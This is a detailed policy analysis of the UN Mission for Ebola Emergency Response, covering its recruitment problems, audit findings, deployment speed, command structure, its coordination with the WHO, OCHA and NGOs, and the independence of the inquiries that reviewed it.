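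The Secretariat fills urgent vacancies from rosters, lists of people it has already assessed and approved. These rosters reflected its usual work, such as running peacekeeping missions. They lacked qualified epidemiologists to trace how the virus was spreading, qualified anthropologists to help responders understand burial customs and local distrust, and people who could manage the care of Ebola patients. An exception to the hiring rules was therefore of limited use in filling these jobs.

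Many suitable people worked elsewhere in the UN system, mainly for the WHO, but Ban could not simply transfer them. The specialized agencies have their own staff rules, which sometimes conflicted with the Secretariat's. There were no standing agreements on staff loans, so officials had to arrange them during the epidemic. The advisory committee had recommended that the mission rely on short-term staff loans until its likely lifespan was clearer. This was sensible advice about cost, but it made the mission depend on loans whose terms had not been agreed beforehand.

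The lack of guaranteed medical evacuation, which had already kept doctors away from the WHO's response, was also a major obstacle to recruiting for the mission, according to Lupel and Snyder. Evacuating a patient required specially equipped aircraft and a country willing to provide a hospital bed. Ban, WHO Director-General Margaret Chan, Nabarro and two other senior UN officials pressed governments for help. Governments agreed only case by case, and the UN never obtained a standing agreement for its infected staff, though it eventually arranged treatment for them within the affected countries.

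The mission also struggled to find field crisis managers, who were supposed to coordinate the response in individual districts. Some candidates lacked the right skills and others were unwilling to go. Several governments told Ban's reviewers that some of those who went were too junior or inexperienced to coordinate the organizations working there.

Banbury described the hiring rules in a March 2016 New York Times article, *I Love the U.N., but It Is Failing*. He wrote that the UN took an average of 213 days to recruit someone. During the epidemic, he wanted to move a colleague from South Sudan to Accra, but was told that she first needed a new medical clearance. He also admitted breaking the rules to hire an anthropologist as an independent contractor, because the mission needed to understand burial traditions before it could persuade people to change them.

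Banbury had led the slow build-up, so he had some motive to blame the rules for it. But Ban's reviewers and Lupel and Snyder describe much the same problems, including the lack of anthropologists on the rosters. The average recruitment time of 213 days also shows how much the mission needed exceptions to the rules. At that pace, someone whose recruitment began on 19 September 2014 would have started work on 20 April 2015, about three months before the mission closed.

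UN officials could largely have settled rosters and loan agreements before the epidemic. Medical evacuation was harder to arrange because it depended on governments accepting infected patients. A different kind of emergency would require different specialists, but the Secretariat would face the same delay if they were not already on its rosters.

### The audit and the missing paperwork

The mission saved time at the start but lost some of it at the end. The Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), the UN's internal auditor, reported on the mission in October 2015. The published summary of its *Audit of the United Nations Mission for Ebola Emergency Response* describes the overall results as "partially satisfactory", although the summary's ratings field lists "Satisfactory". OIOS made two recommendations, both classed as important rather than critical, and management carried them out.

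Property records were the clearest problem. In August 2015, after the mission had closed, officials approved the transfer of 297 assets and 21,991 expendable items that it had already handed over to UN bodies, governments and charities. Approval should normally have come first. Ban's review attributed the delay to urgent operational needs and the mission's short life, but also acknowledged that the mission had started with too few property experts and had not properly followed some procedures.

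In the same review, Ban wrote that the donations to governments and response partners fully complied with the UN's financial rules and the special measures. The two statements may be compatible, since the mission had special authority to dispose of property and eventually obtained approval. But later approval is a weak safeguard, because an official who finds a transfer unjustified can hardly get the goods back.

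The following property values from Ban's review show the scale of the problem. They cover assets such as vehicles and communications equipment. The current value is the purchase value less depreciation.

| Recipient | Items | Purchase value | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other UN missions | 2,308 | $9.2 million | $5.9 million |
| Other Secretariat bodies | 32 | $0.2 million | Under $0.1 million |
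| UN agencies, funds and programmes | 37 | $1.7 million | $0.7 million |
| Governments and non-governmental organizations | 871 | $10.1 million | $2.2 million |

Governments and non-governmental organizations received almost half of the mission's property by purchase value, but only a quarter by current value. Much of what they received was old, including 359 used UN vehicles that the mission donated. Other UN missions got the newer equipment. This made financial sense for the UN, but it left the affected countries with the items most likely to need repair.

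These findings show poor record-keeping during a hurried operation, but they are not evidence of fraud or large losses. The poor records were probably an acceptable trade-off for getting vehicles to epidemiologists sooner. Member states still had reason to complain about the information they received. A United Nations meeting summary from 2017 records criticism that the mission had spent money on administrative structures rather than operations, and that Ban's review lacked the details the Assembly had requested about asset disposal.

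The review was also slow. The United Nations advisory committee's exchange with Ban's representatives about the lessons-learned report lasted about ten months, as long as the mission itself. According to the committee, it met them on 31 March 2016 and received their last written answers on 10 February 2017.

### How fast the mission deployed

How quickly the UN set up the mission depends on the starting date. The Assembly endorsed it 2 days after Ban's letters, 21 days after the presidents' appeal and 42 days after the WHO's declaration. These figures leave out the time the mission then needed to become useful.

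| Date | Days since the Assembly's endorsement | Stage of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2014 | 0 | The Assembly endorses the mission |
| 9 October | 20 | The Assembly authorizes $49.9 million |
| 14 October | 25 | The mission has 84 international staff in the region |
| 31 October to 14 November | 42 to 56 | Full capacity, if it took six to eight weeks from the endorsement |
| 31 December | 103 | The mission has 211 international staff and other personnel in the region |

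The mission already had more than 50 staff in West Africa when the Assembly's budget committee approved its first funding request, according to a United Nations press release. It also met its 30-day target for sending advance teams to Ghana and opening offices in the three affected countries.

The estimate of six to eight weeks comes from Lupel and Snyder, who drew on work by Adam Kamradt-Scott, a specialist in global health security. They thought this could be considered fast for the UN but was not ideal in the circumstances. It may have taken longer, since they date the mission's second stage, which followed full operating capacity, to January 2015, and staff numbers were near their peak only at the end of December. The mission could have had its vehicles, telephones and managers in place earlier while still lacking many of its specialists.

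The growth of the epidemic gives a sense of what a delay of six to eight weeks could mean. Reported cases rose from 528 on 18 June to 5,335 on 14 September, a factor of 10.1 in 88 days. A quantity that grows at a steady rate doubles 3.34 times in reaching 10.1 times its original size. Dividing 88 days by 3.34 gives a doubling time of about 26 days:

doubling time = 88 × ln 2 ÷ ln(5,335 ÷ 528) ≈ 26 days

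At that rate, total cases would triple in six weeks and reach about 4.4 times their original number in eight, rising from 5,335 to roughly 16,000 and then 23,000. UN officials in September were using a doubling time of about three weeks, which would mean a fourfold increase in six weeks and a more than sixfold increase in eight.

The growth in cases slowed after mid-September. The United Nations' *Letter dated 12 January 2015 from the Secretary-General* (2015) gives a total of 20,206 cases by 31 December 2014, 3.8 times the number on 14 September, 108 days earlier. The average doubling time over that period was therefore about 56 days. If the earlier rate had continued, the total would have passed 90,000. A projection from the earlier rate thus shows the risk that Ban faced when he created the mission, but it overstates the harm that the slow build-up could have caused. It also does not explain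 why growth slowed.

### Was the mission too late?

It was late in two ways: Ban created it late, and it then took too long to reach full strength.

Ban made his decision almost three months after MSF said the epidemic was out of control, and the projections by Meltzer and colleagues suggest that even a month's delay could lead to many more cases.

The delay happened before the mission existed, so the mission can hardly be blamed for it. Most of the responsibility lies with the WHO, which was slow to raise the alarm, and with the relief chiefs and governments that did not treat the outbreak as a general emergency. Ban also took 19 days after the presidents' appeal to propose the mission, and spent nine of them trying the less disruptive emergency mechanism.

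The slow build-up was the mission's own problem, although its managers had inherited many of the causes. If the UN had already had suitable rosters, loan agreements and evacuation plans, and the mission could have reached full capacity in two weeks, it would have been ready on 3 October. That is four to six weeks earlier than the actual date, which fell between 31 October and 14 November.

If Ban had instead created the mission on 8 August, the day of the WHO's declaration, but its staff had arrived just as slowly, it would have reached full capacity between 19 September and 3 October, six weeks earlier than it did. Better preparation could therefore have saved almost as much time as an earlier decision.

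An earlier decision would probably still have done more good. The mission, established on 19 September, was useful even during its build-up, when it moved vehicles, opened offices and helped other organizations to expand. Starting earlier would have brought forward both this partial help and the full deployment, to a time when there were fewer patients to isolate and fewer contacts to trace.

Creating the mission in early August might not have gained a full six weeks. The three presidents had not yet asked for a UN-led response, and the mission needed their consent. Foreign governments had not yet announced their large military deployments, and doctors had no more assurance of evacuation than they had in September. Recruiting staff might have taken longer than it actually did.

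## Command structure and the headquarters in Accra

When the mission deployed to West Africa in the autumn of 2014, it used a hierarchy that planners had borrowed largely from UN peacekeeping. Instructions went from New York to Accra, then to an office in each affected country, and then to the districts. But most of the UN's Ebola responders worked for agencies outside this chain, and within a few months their objections had changed how the mission operated.

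### The chain of command

| Post | Where | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Office of the Secretary-General | New York | Oversaw the mission and settled problems with the heads of UN agencies |
| Head of mission | Accra | Ran the UN's operations across the region |
| Ebola Crisis Managers | One in each affected country | Led the country office and dealt with the government, donors and UN agencies |
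| Field crisis managers | Districts | Helped local authorities plan and find gaps in the response |

The head of mission held the rank of Under-Secretary-General and reported directly to Ban. The Ebola Crisis Managers were Assistant Secretaries-General, one grade lower. Member states complained about the number of senior posts, but the United Nations lessons-learned report defended these particular posts on the grounds that only officials of that rank could deal with governments and agency heads at the highest level.

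From October 2014 until the mission closed, Ban's Executive Office also convened the heads of the main UN agencies and of the Secretariat departments that supported the mission. The head of mission could bring problems to these meetings for quick decisions, and the heads of the specialized agencies could agree to actions that the mission's headquarters in Accra could not order.

By 1 February 2015 the mission had 41 field crisis managers, 18 of them in Sierra Leone, 15 in Liberia and 8 in Guinea, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 February 2015 from the Secretary-General* (2015). In Sierra Leone they helped district command centres identify needs and gaps. Liberia had enough of them to cover every county. In Guinea, the field crisis managers and five information officers covered only 11 of 35 prefectures. The mission's chain of command was weakest at this local level. Ban's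 reviewers found that the field crisis managers' role was not always clearly defined, whereas the WHO's own field coordinators had a clear one.

David Nabarro, the Special Envoy on Ebola, was outside the mission's chain of command and had the same rank as its head. He worked on strategy with the WHO, raised money, and held weekly meetings of the Global Ebola Response Coalition, where governments, agencies and charities exchanged information. In September 2014 the United Nations advisory committee on budgets noted how many senior officials shared the leadership and urged Ban to keep their work coherent. The overlap between Nabarro and the head of mission proved useful, because Nabarro often supplied the medical strategy in the region while the mission lacked a senior WHO deputy.

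### What came from peacekeeping and what was new

Many of the mission's designers were on loan from the Secretariat's peacekeeping and field support departments. They started from the "integrated mission", a peacekeeping operation in which a single Special Representative tries to get all the UN bodies in a country to follow one strategy. Lupel and Snyder also trace the mission's logistics, recruitment, financing and centralized command to peacekeeping. The Secretariat considered making it a special political mission, a category for civilian political work, before budgeting it under humanitarian assistance.

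The main novelty was the mission's territory. It covered three countries from a headquarters in Ghana, which had no Ebola, whereas peacekeepers have their headquarters in the country where they work. The mission also had its own medical side, with the WHO leading on matters such as laboratories and case finding. Ban had left room for more countries to join, and Mali asked to after its first case in late October 2014. The mission opened an office in Bamako on 26 November under Ibrahima Socé Fall of Senegal, according to the United Nations (2015), and brought in equipment from Liberia. Mali was free of Ebola by 18 January. The outbreak was small, and Ban gave most of the credit to the Malian government's early preparations, so the episode is weak evidence that the mission contained it. It gives better support to the regional design, because Ban could open an office in another country without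 a new resolution and use equipment that was already nearby.

The same design encouraged planners to treat the affected countries alike. The first plan gave all three country offices the same number of posts, although the UN started from a different position in each country. Liberia had a peacekeeping mission with field offices, and the Ebola Crisis Manager there sat on its senior management team. Britain had a strong presence in Sierra Leone. Guinea had no comparable outside help, and by some accounts the response there was slower.

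### Three heads of mission

Anthony Banbury ran the mission during its build-up. Staff called its priorities the three Bs: beds for patients, burial teams, and behaviour changes to slow transmission. Banbury's office in Accra made the main planning and operational decisions, relying more on advice from senior WHO officials than on information from the field.

Ismail Ould Cheikh Ahmed of Mauritania took over on 4 January 2015, with "Countries–Communities–Coordination" as his motto. He gave the Ebola Crisis Managers more support and sent more staff to the districts. On 18 February, he reported in his *Statement to the General Assembly by Ismail Ould Cheikh Ahmed* (2015) that Liberia had seen fewer than five new cases a week for several weeks, while Guinea and Sierra Leone had small, scattered outbreaks. He was moving people and equipment from Liberia to the other two countries. He wanted to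 control the outbreak before the rainy season, when bad roads would cut off remote districts and malaria cases could be mistaken for Ebola.

Peter Graaff, until then the Ebola Crisis Manager for Liberia, became acting head in April. He had long experience in international health, and the remaining work was mostly technical. Cases were no longer falling. *Ending Ebola before rainy season imperative, says new acting head of UNMEER* (United Nations, 2015) reports 33 confirmed cases in the week to 19 April, after 37 and 30 in the preceding weeks. Responders now had to trace every chain of transmission, and the WHO became more prominent within the mission as large construction and transport jobs ended.

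Ban's reviewers and Lupel and Snyder both describe a succession of leaders whose skills matched the stages of the epidemic, with a logistics specialist followed by a coalition builder and then a health expert. The match was real, but it cannot have been as neat at the time as it looks in hindsight. Graaff got the job when Ban made Ould Cheikh Ahmed his envoy for Yemen, a move unrelated to Ebola.

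The management style also began to change before the mission first changed heads. The lessons-learned report dates the move towards coordination to December 2014, and describes as a critical change a November operation around Freetown, where the mission had started to favour small, mobile responses over large fixed treatment units. Ban announced his choice of Ould Cheikh Ahmed in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 9 December 2014 from the Secretary-General* (2014), so the new style and the new head may both have been responses to the same complaints.

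### How the agencies won a seat

The complaints came mainly from humanitarian agencies. Their staff were used to more horizontal management and found the mission's hierarchy alien, according to the Global Observatory's *Reimagining Crisis Response*. They also had to learn new procedures during the epidemic, although they already knew OCHA's. International charities, local civil society and representatives of the affected communities had been largely absent from the early consultations.

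The mission had few resources of its own and couldn't do much of the work itself, so it needed UNICEF, the World Food Programme and others to adopt its priorities. This gave the agencies some leverage. From December 2014, agency heads used the Executive Office's meetings to press for a larger role. In February 2015 the mission set up a regional Coordination Board, which brought frontline UN agencies into the mission's management and strategic decisions.

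The Board addressed the UN agencies' complaint better than anyone else's. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies was the only non-governmental humanitarian organization with a formal place on it, and the others generally told Ban's reviewers that they had too little contact with the mission. MSF at the time was running eight treatment units and two transit centres in the three countries, with more than 650 beds. The Board also brought the agencies in late, in the mission's fifth month, when the worst of the epidemic was over.

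### Did central command save time?

Participants in both of the reviewers' high-level round tables, one for governments and one for UN leaders, thought that the mission had needed a command structure to make decisions quickly and expand the response. Speed mattered because, at the rate of growth officials assumed in September 2014, the epidemic could have doubled in size during three weeks of consultation.

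Lupel and Snyder are more cautious, writing that central command "may have helped" to speed up the response. Nobody seems to have measured the effect. Giving one person the authority to spend money and move equipment probably saved time, but the benefit of leaving out people who had been fighting Ebola for months is less clear. Banbury could have consulted the agencies more while using the same assessed money, standby contracts and borrowed equipment.

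Because of the exclusion, planners did not hear from people already working in the districts, who knew which places lacked laboratories or transport and which organizations could provide them. With that information, planners might have designed a different office for each of the three countries and spent less time later moving posts around.

The head of mission could give orders to a few hundred people at most and had to persuade everyone else, so "command" described only part of the job. The people Ban's reviewers heard from said overwhelmingly that even a mission with a command structure has to win over the organizations that carry out its plans. Ban's original proposal had promised both operational direction and close coordination, but the early mission put most of its effort into direction.

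### The case for Accra and against its size

Ban's planners chose Accra mainly for safety and access. Airlines had stopped flying to the affected countries, forecasts were alarming, and potential recruits feared infection. Ghana offered support, the World Food Programme had a supply depot there, and an air bridge could carry people and goods onwards.

Basing the headquarters in Accra broke with the usual practice of both groups the mission needed. Humanitarian agencies try to work as close to an emergency as they can, and peacekeepers live in the country they serve. Several frontline responders told researchers that they had only peripheral contact with mission staff. Some government representatives and partner organizations thought a headquarters in one of the affected countries would have made decisions faster.

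Accra was a reasonable choice in September 2014, when nobody knew that the growth in cases was about to slow. Monrovia was the obvious alternative because the UN's peacekeepers already had offices and transport in Liberia. But Liberia was recording more than 350 new cases a week in mid-September, and the UN could not guarantee that it would evacuate infected staff, so a headquarters there might have had even more trouble finding staff.

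The size of the headquarters is much harder to defend. The first budget put 37 per cent of the posts planned for Ghana and the three affected countries in Accra. Participants at all three of the reviewers' round tables, including one in Dakar with officials from the affected countries and frontline charities, agreed that the headquarters should have been considerably lighter. UN agencies had an interest in saying so, because a smaller headquarters would have left more of the work to them, but governments, which had no such interest, reached the same conclusion.

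The mission was also cut off from the agencies' regional bureaus. It had planned a liaison office for them in Dakar. Lupel and Snyder list that office as part of the mission, but the agencies told Ban's reviewers that the planned liaison capacity never materialized.

In December 2014 the General Assembly encouraged Ban to move resources from headquarters to the front lines. In June 2015 the Assembly still held "strong views" that he had not fully dealt with its concern about the staffing structure, according to the United Nations' *Special subjects relating to the programme budget for the biennium 2014–2015* (2015). By then the Accra headquarters had been closed for almost four weeks, except as a transit hub. Arguably, the mission had needed only a transit hub there from the start, and most of its planners should have been in the affected countries as soon as travel allowed.

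### Why the Ebola Crisis Managers stayed

In October 2014 Ban appointed Marcel Rudasingwa of Rwanda to lead the office in Guinea, Graaff to lead the one in Liberia and Amadu Kamara of the United States to lead the one in Sierra Leone. The lessons-learned report describes this kind of leadership as one of the mission's most valuable contributions.

Each government could contact one Ebola Crisis Manager about the UN's Ebola work, instead of several agencies with their own priorities. The managers met officials frequently, spoke for the UN to donors and helped when partners disagreed about strategy. In Guinea, the mission also set up a group to coordinate donors.

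The UN already had a resident coordinator in each country, an official who leads its local team of agencies. The Ebola Crisis Managers had more influence and better access to government than these coordinators, helped by their rank, Ban's personal backing and having a single problem to deal with. Participants in Dakar compared the job to that of a humanitarian coordinator, the official who leads relief work in a major crisis, but thought the Ebola Crisis Managers had more power to bring people together and act.

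Charities and civil society groups found the UN's Ebola coordination too inward-looking. Working more closely with the resident coordinators would also have made the later move to recovery easier.

In discussions in June and July 2015, the heads of the UN agencies unanimously chose to keep the Ebola Crisis Managers after the mission ended. The managers stayed on in Guinea and Sierra Leone under the WHO's oversight, while the resident coordinators took charge of recovery. In Liberia, the peacekeeping mission's deputy head, who was also the resident coordinator, led the UN's remaining Ebola work, according to the United Nations' *UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER)*.

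The agencies that had opposed the mission's central command thus kept the Ebola Crisis Managers, its most senior officials in the field. They evidently objected less to strong leadership than to leadership from a distance. The UN could perhaps have appointed crisis managers in August 2014 without setting up a regional headquarters. But the managers who stayed on in 2015 had built working relationships over several months and had few cases to deal with. In October 2014 they had needed the aircraft, vehicles and ready money that came with the mission.

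## How work was divided with the WHO and other agencies

The Ebola Crisis Managers could offer aircraft, vehicles and ready money, but the people who traced contacts, treated patients and buried the dead mostly worked for other organizations. In mid-October 2014, four weeks after the General Assembly endorsed the mission, UN leaders met in Accra and agreed who would lead each part of the response. The agreement was sensible within its limits, but the mission also took on tasks that other bodies did better and made little use of OCHA, the UN's disaster-relief office.

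### The agreement at Accra

The planning conference ran from 15 to 18 October. Anthony Banbury, the head of mission, met there with Margaret Chan of the WHO and David Nabarro, as well as the head of the World Food Programme and Ban's chief of staff, according to a United Nations (2014) situation report. They were working towards the UN's goal of isolating 70 per cent of Ebola patients and making 70 per cent of burials safe by 1 December. The framework they adopted had four "lines of action", each with a lead organization.

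| Line of action | What it involved | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Case finding | Looking for new patients, tracing their contacts and testing samples | WHO |
| Case management | Isolating and treating patients | WHO |
| Safe burials | Burying the dead without infecting mourners | International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) |
| Community engagement | Persuading people to report illness and change risky customs | UNICEF |

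Other organizations took on supporting tasks. The World Food Programme provided logistics bases and transport. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) organized pay for response workers, and Lupel and Snyder report that it linked nearly 38,000 health workers to cash or electronic payment schemes. The agreement also included the IFRC, which is outside the UN system. In Guinea, the IFRC planned to help the authorities coordinate burials and house disinfection nationwide.

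The mission led none of the four lines. The United Nations lessons-learned report describes it as a facilitator, whose staff would look for gaps and get the best-placed organization to fill them. For an operation around Freetown in November, for example, the mission assembled a team that included senior WHO staff and flew in ambulances and a European Union laboratory from Liberia. It also brought in statisticians and anthropologists from outside the UN.

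The agencies adopted the framework unanimously, but the leaders of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had the final decision on strategy. When the conference closed, UNMEER (2014) said it would consult the three governments further, and Banbury set off to see them the following week. On 26 October, UNMEER (2014) reported that the presidents and their senior Ebola officials had given "input and direction".

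Some critics thought the UN should have started with the governments. In *The Ebola response in West Africa*, a study for the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, DuBois, Wake and colleagues (2015) noted that the affected countries took no part when the mission, Nabarro and the WHO developed the initial strategy. Yet by October each country had a national body for running the response. They argued that the UN could have built on these bodies, and that much of the UN's own response was irrelevant before it began. The claim of irrelevance is too strong, since responders in all three countries used the mission's aircraft and vehicles, and member states told Ban's reviewers that the mission had helped to get the national operations centres working.

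### What people expected the mission to do

The four lines of action covered only part of what the UN had publicly promised. Ban's September letter had set five priorities, including essential services and stability, and Nabarro's office arranged the five under the acronym STEPP. According to a later UN account, responders concentrated on stopping the outbreak and treating the infected while cases were rising fast. But the mission's public description remained broader. Devex, a news organization for aid workers, listed all five priorities as the mission's goals in *How UNMEER is leading the fight against Ebola* before describing the narrower work on the ground.

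UN bodies told Ban's reviewers of a "severe disconnect" between what people expected of the mission and what it had the resources to do. According to the United Nations lessons-learned report, the Accra conference clarified that STEPP was a plan for the whole UN system and that the mission's own job was smaller. That helped the agencies at the conference, but a charity that ran schools or food programmes could easily have kept expecting the mission to deal with problems in education or food supply too.

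A more damaging misunderstanding concerned whom the mission would coordinate. In August, according to a UN account, the three presidents had asked the UN to lead the coordination of the whole international response. On 12 November, more than three weeks after the Accra conference, the UN suggested in a letter to the General Assembly that the mission would "scale up and lead the efforts of" international and local non-governmental organizations (NGOs), among others. Lupel and Snyder quote the letter but write that the mission concentrated on coordinating the UN's own response. Some NGOs expected it to coordinate them too, because OCHA does so in ordinary humanitarian emergencies.

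In March and April 2015, DuBois and colleagues found that important NGOs still had little idea what the mission was for. Joanne Liu, the president of MSF, told them that MSF had learned only in September 2015 that the mission saw its coordinating role as limited to the UN. The mission had closed by then, so MSF had run treatment units alongside it throughout its existence without knowing this.

NGOs without medical expertise had the most trouble finding a role, although some had worked in the affected communities for years and knew people there. A WHO official told DuBois and colleagues that many key NGOs were "outside the tent". The study links this exclusion to a strategy that favoured treatment beds over work with communities. In September 2014, American and British government donors pressed Oxfam to do more medical work. Oxfam argued for water, sanitation and community projects instead,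 but persuaded the donors only much later. An official of another NGO, in Liberia, said it had to build community care centres (small local isolation units) to get an American grant, although its staff could see that the outbreak was changing.

The donors, not the mission, set those conditions. But if the mission had met regularly with NGOs, it might have learned earlier that the demand for beds was shifting, and it could have raised this with the donors.

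Nabarro later made the best case for including NGOs. In *WHO steps up its role in health emergencies* (2015), an interview with Fiona Fleck, he compared a body such as the mission to the conductor of an orchestra and said that thousands of NGOs "yearn for effective coordination and clear direction". If he was right that NGOs wanted this, the mission had little reason to limit its coordination to the UN.

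### Tasks that other bodies did better

Ban had promised that the WHO would keep the lead on health, so the original plan gave the mission a deputy head nominated by the WHO. At Accra, the agencies agreed instead that the WHO Director-General's special representative for Ebola would travel around the region, because the outbreak was moving fast and the strategy had to be adjusted to local conditions. A WHO director also oversaw the mission's health work, but Ban's reviewers thought the mission needed WHO staff who stayed longer.

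The United Nations lessons-learned report concluded that the mission would have been better served by a senior WHO deputy based with it from the start, although it would still have needed travelling experts. Such a deputy could also have helped find epidemiologists sooner. The WHO later kept a senior official in the region more continuously, and people who worked with that official praised the resulting changes in strategy. This is some evidence for the original plan, though by then the epidemic was also smaller and the mission better staffed.

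The mission interfered more directly with other bodies in information management. In an epidemic, this means collecting reports of cases, beds, burials and supplies from many districts and turning them into something planners can use. The WHO led the technical side, and OCHA had been sending information specialists to the region since March 2014. The mission took on information management anyway, and Ban's reviewers used it as their main example of a job the mission should have left to others. Nobody seems to have measured the effect, but parallel reporting systems can make field staff report the same facts twice and give planners conflicting figures.

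The division of work was less clear-cut for coordination in the districts. The mission had 41 field crisis managers, while the WHO reported that its operation had, at its peak, more than 700 staff across all 63 districts, prefectures and counties of the three countries. That is about 11 WHO staff per district, compared with fewer than one field crisis manager.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because somebody had to chair meetings and settle disputes between organizations, and most epidemiologists are not there to do that. OCHA could probably have supplied better people for this than the mission did, because it keeps lists of experienced coordinators who can deploy at short notice, whereas the mission had to recruit for a new and poorly defined job. When a WHO-led arrangement replaced the mission in August 2015, OCHA took over coordination in the field.

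The mission briefly tried to buy supplies centrally, which also overlapped with other agencies' work. The WHO led procurement for treatment units, and UNICEF had delivered more than 8,000 tonnes of supplies by mid-2015, in its largest supply operation up to that time.

The mission did best where the Secretariat had something the agencies lacked, such as standby aircraft, spare peacekeeping vehicles or access to presidents, and worst where it duplicated something they already had. Ban's reviewers similarly wrote that the mission worked well as a strategic facilitator but added considerably less when it became involved in operations or the technical response.

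### Why OCHA and the clusters mattered

The mission organized the response around the four lines of action, which it called pillars, instead of the cluster system. Clusters bring NGOs and UN agencies together under a lead agency that is also the "provider of last resort", meaning it should fill a serious gap itself if nobody else can.

An evaluation that UNICEF (2017) commissioned from outside consultants found that the mission's structure was added to a response already in progress and partly undermined coordination among the agencies. UNICEF had wanted to lead on community engagement, but no global cluster existed for it, and the agency had few people ready to run one. In an August 2014 note, UNICEF had warned that it might fail to fulfil "a mandate we have asked for". In Sierra Leone, its communication specialists had to learn on the job how to coordinate other organizations, and the work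 was slow and weak at first.

Child protection, education, and water and sanitation had no pillar. UNICEF and its partners set up child-protection groups in all three countries by November 2014, but UNICEF did not meet its targets for supporting Ebola orphans there until September 2015. The missing pillar cannot have been the only reason for the delay, since the evaluators also criticized UNICEF for concentrating on stopping transmission at the expense of children's other needs.

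Liberia offers a partial test of the cluster system, because it was the only one of the three countries to have the full system, from September 2014. A senior UN staff member told DuBois and colleagues that the response there was tidier, more information flowed and everyone had a better idea of where they fitted in. In Sierra Leone, NGOs in effect recreated a cluster, with a British-funded consortium for work with communities. But Liberia also had a UN peacekeeping mission and a much-praised national response, so the clusters may have contributed only a little to the better coordination there.

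The mission sometimes found the clusters useful. In October 2014, the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster (2014) stated that it had not been formally activated for Ebola, but that the mission had told the World Food Programme, the cluster's global lead, to respond as if it had been. If the mission could use a cluster for telephones and internet connections, it could probably have used others for schools or water.

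OCHA sent a disaster assessment team to Liberia in September 2014, and more than 140 of its staff supported the response after the mission began, working through the mission, the WHO and the UN resident coordinators. They tracked money, managed information and helped with coordination. But because the agency heads had not declared a level-three emergency, OCHA sent fewer people and fewer of its usual tools than it would have if they had. Many of the people Ban's reviewers interviewed blamed this for gaps in coordination. Governments complained, for example, that the mission had not done more to track donors' money in each country as it arrived. Nabarro's office and OCHA compiled the figures afterwards.

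The resident coordinators lost influence too. According to DuBois and colleagues, the head of UNDP, their superior, told them to stand down while the mission took over. The study also reports that the mission's arrival ended the Ebola plans that UN teams had drafted in all three countries.

There were reasonable arguments against relying on the clusters. The UN High-level Panel noted that they were designed for humanitarian catastrophes and recorded doubts that they could provide direct command. Large UN agencies also resented them for taking away power, and NGOs thought the UN dominated the clusters.

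DuBois and colleagues also suggest that doing without a full humanitarian response may have helped national governments take charge. The evidence for this is weak, because the government their interviewees praised most was Liberia's, which took charge while the humanitarian clusters were operating.

### Five inquiries and their interests

At least five inquiries assessed the mission in the 18 months after the epidemic peaked. Most had some connection to an organization involved in the response.

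| Inquiry | Who set it up | Who carried it out | Published or completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola Interim Assessment Panel | The WHO's Director-General, at member states' request | Outside experts | July 2015 |
| DuBois and colleagues | The Overseas Development Institute | Researchers, including former MSF and OCHA officials | October 2015 |
| Harvard and London School of Hygiene panel | The two universities | Members from universities, foundations, think tanks and NGOs | November 2015 |
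| UN High-level Panel | Ban | Senior political figures | January 2016 |
| United Nations lessons-learned report | Ban, at the General Assembly's request | Ban's office, with the International Peace Institute | March 2016 |

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel mainly examined the WHO. Its first report, *2014 Ebola virus disease outbreak and follow-up to the Special Session* (2015), records that its members met the mission's representatives as well as WHO staff, NGOs and governments. *The Ebola Outbreak* (Mackey 2016), a health-policy scholar's comparison of the major inquiries, cites both this panel and the Harvard and London School panel as finding that the mission brought in political and financial support, but that coordination in the affected countries became harder while it was there. For future crises, the Interim Panel recommended that the Secretary-General consider appointing a special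 representative or envoy, but did not recommend a full mission.

The Harvard and London School panel objected in its Lancet report, *Will Ebola Change the Game?*, that the mission had bypassed OCHA, "further blurring the lines of responsibility for international coordination" (quoted in Lupel and Snyder). This is probably the most useful of the outside assessments, because neither university had run any part of the UN's response.

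DuBois and colleagues were harsher and said more about motives. They say that senior UN figures first agreed to call Ebola a health crisis to protect the WHO's interests and its relationships with the three governments, and that Ban turned to peacekeeping methods once it was clear the WHO could not cope. The study's funders included OCHA and MSF, both of which had reason to feel left out. Its lead author had run MSF's British branch until 2014, and one of his colleagues had been a policy chief at OCHA. The researchers interviewed 58 people but could not travel outside the three capitals, and most interviewees worked for international organizations. Their account of what NGOs knew about the mission is valuable, but their claims about what senior UN officials intended need more support.

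The UN High-level Panel was the most sympathetic to the decision to create a mission. According to Lupel and Snyder, it found that no existing arrangement between UN bodies could deal with a health crisis that also affected security, development and human rights. But UNICEF's evaluators cite its report, along with the Interim Panel's, as finding that the mission struggled to coordinate the organizations doing the work and to use what they already had.

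The lessons-learned report came closest to an endorsement, concluding that the evidence "validated" the concept of the mission. Many participants, however, thought a lighter structure could have made much more use of existing bodies. The report also found support for an "improved and streamlined model" with immediate funding, strong leaders and logistics, built on the humanitarian system's own coordination methods.

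In this report, the UN reviewed its own mission. Ban had created the mission, and his Executive Office had supervised it. The same office carried out the review in close collaboration with the International Peace Institute, which moderated the three round tables. All three former heads of mission attended one of them. The evidence was substantial, with 175 interviews and visits to all three countries. But the interviews were confidential, so readers cannot tell how many of the favourable comments came from people who had run the mission.

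The institute's later study by Lupel and Snyder is not independent confirmation of the official review's findings. The terms of the partnership provided for the study, which draws on the same round tables and field research, and Lupel and Snyder thank Ban's team in the acknowledgements. They criticize the mission, especially for neglecting NGOs and affected communities, but where they agree with the review, they are often relying on the same evidence.

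The other inquiries also overlapped. The WHO notes that its evaluation office supported the Interim Panel, and that the panel's recommendations informed the UN High-level Panel. The five inquiries that criticized the mission's coordination are therefore weaker evidence than five independent inquiries would be. The criticism is still convincing, mainly because Ban's own reviewers accepted so much of it. They had good reason to defend the mission's design, but they wrote that OCHA's tools should be used even when another body leads.

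### Had the existing bodies been tried?

Defenders of the mission reply that the existing bodies had their chance to respond, and the epidemic was still growing. Nabarro told Fleck that the three presidents "felt abandoned". He was hardly neutral, since he helped Ban and Chan plan the response, but the record before September 2014 supports him.

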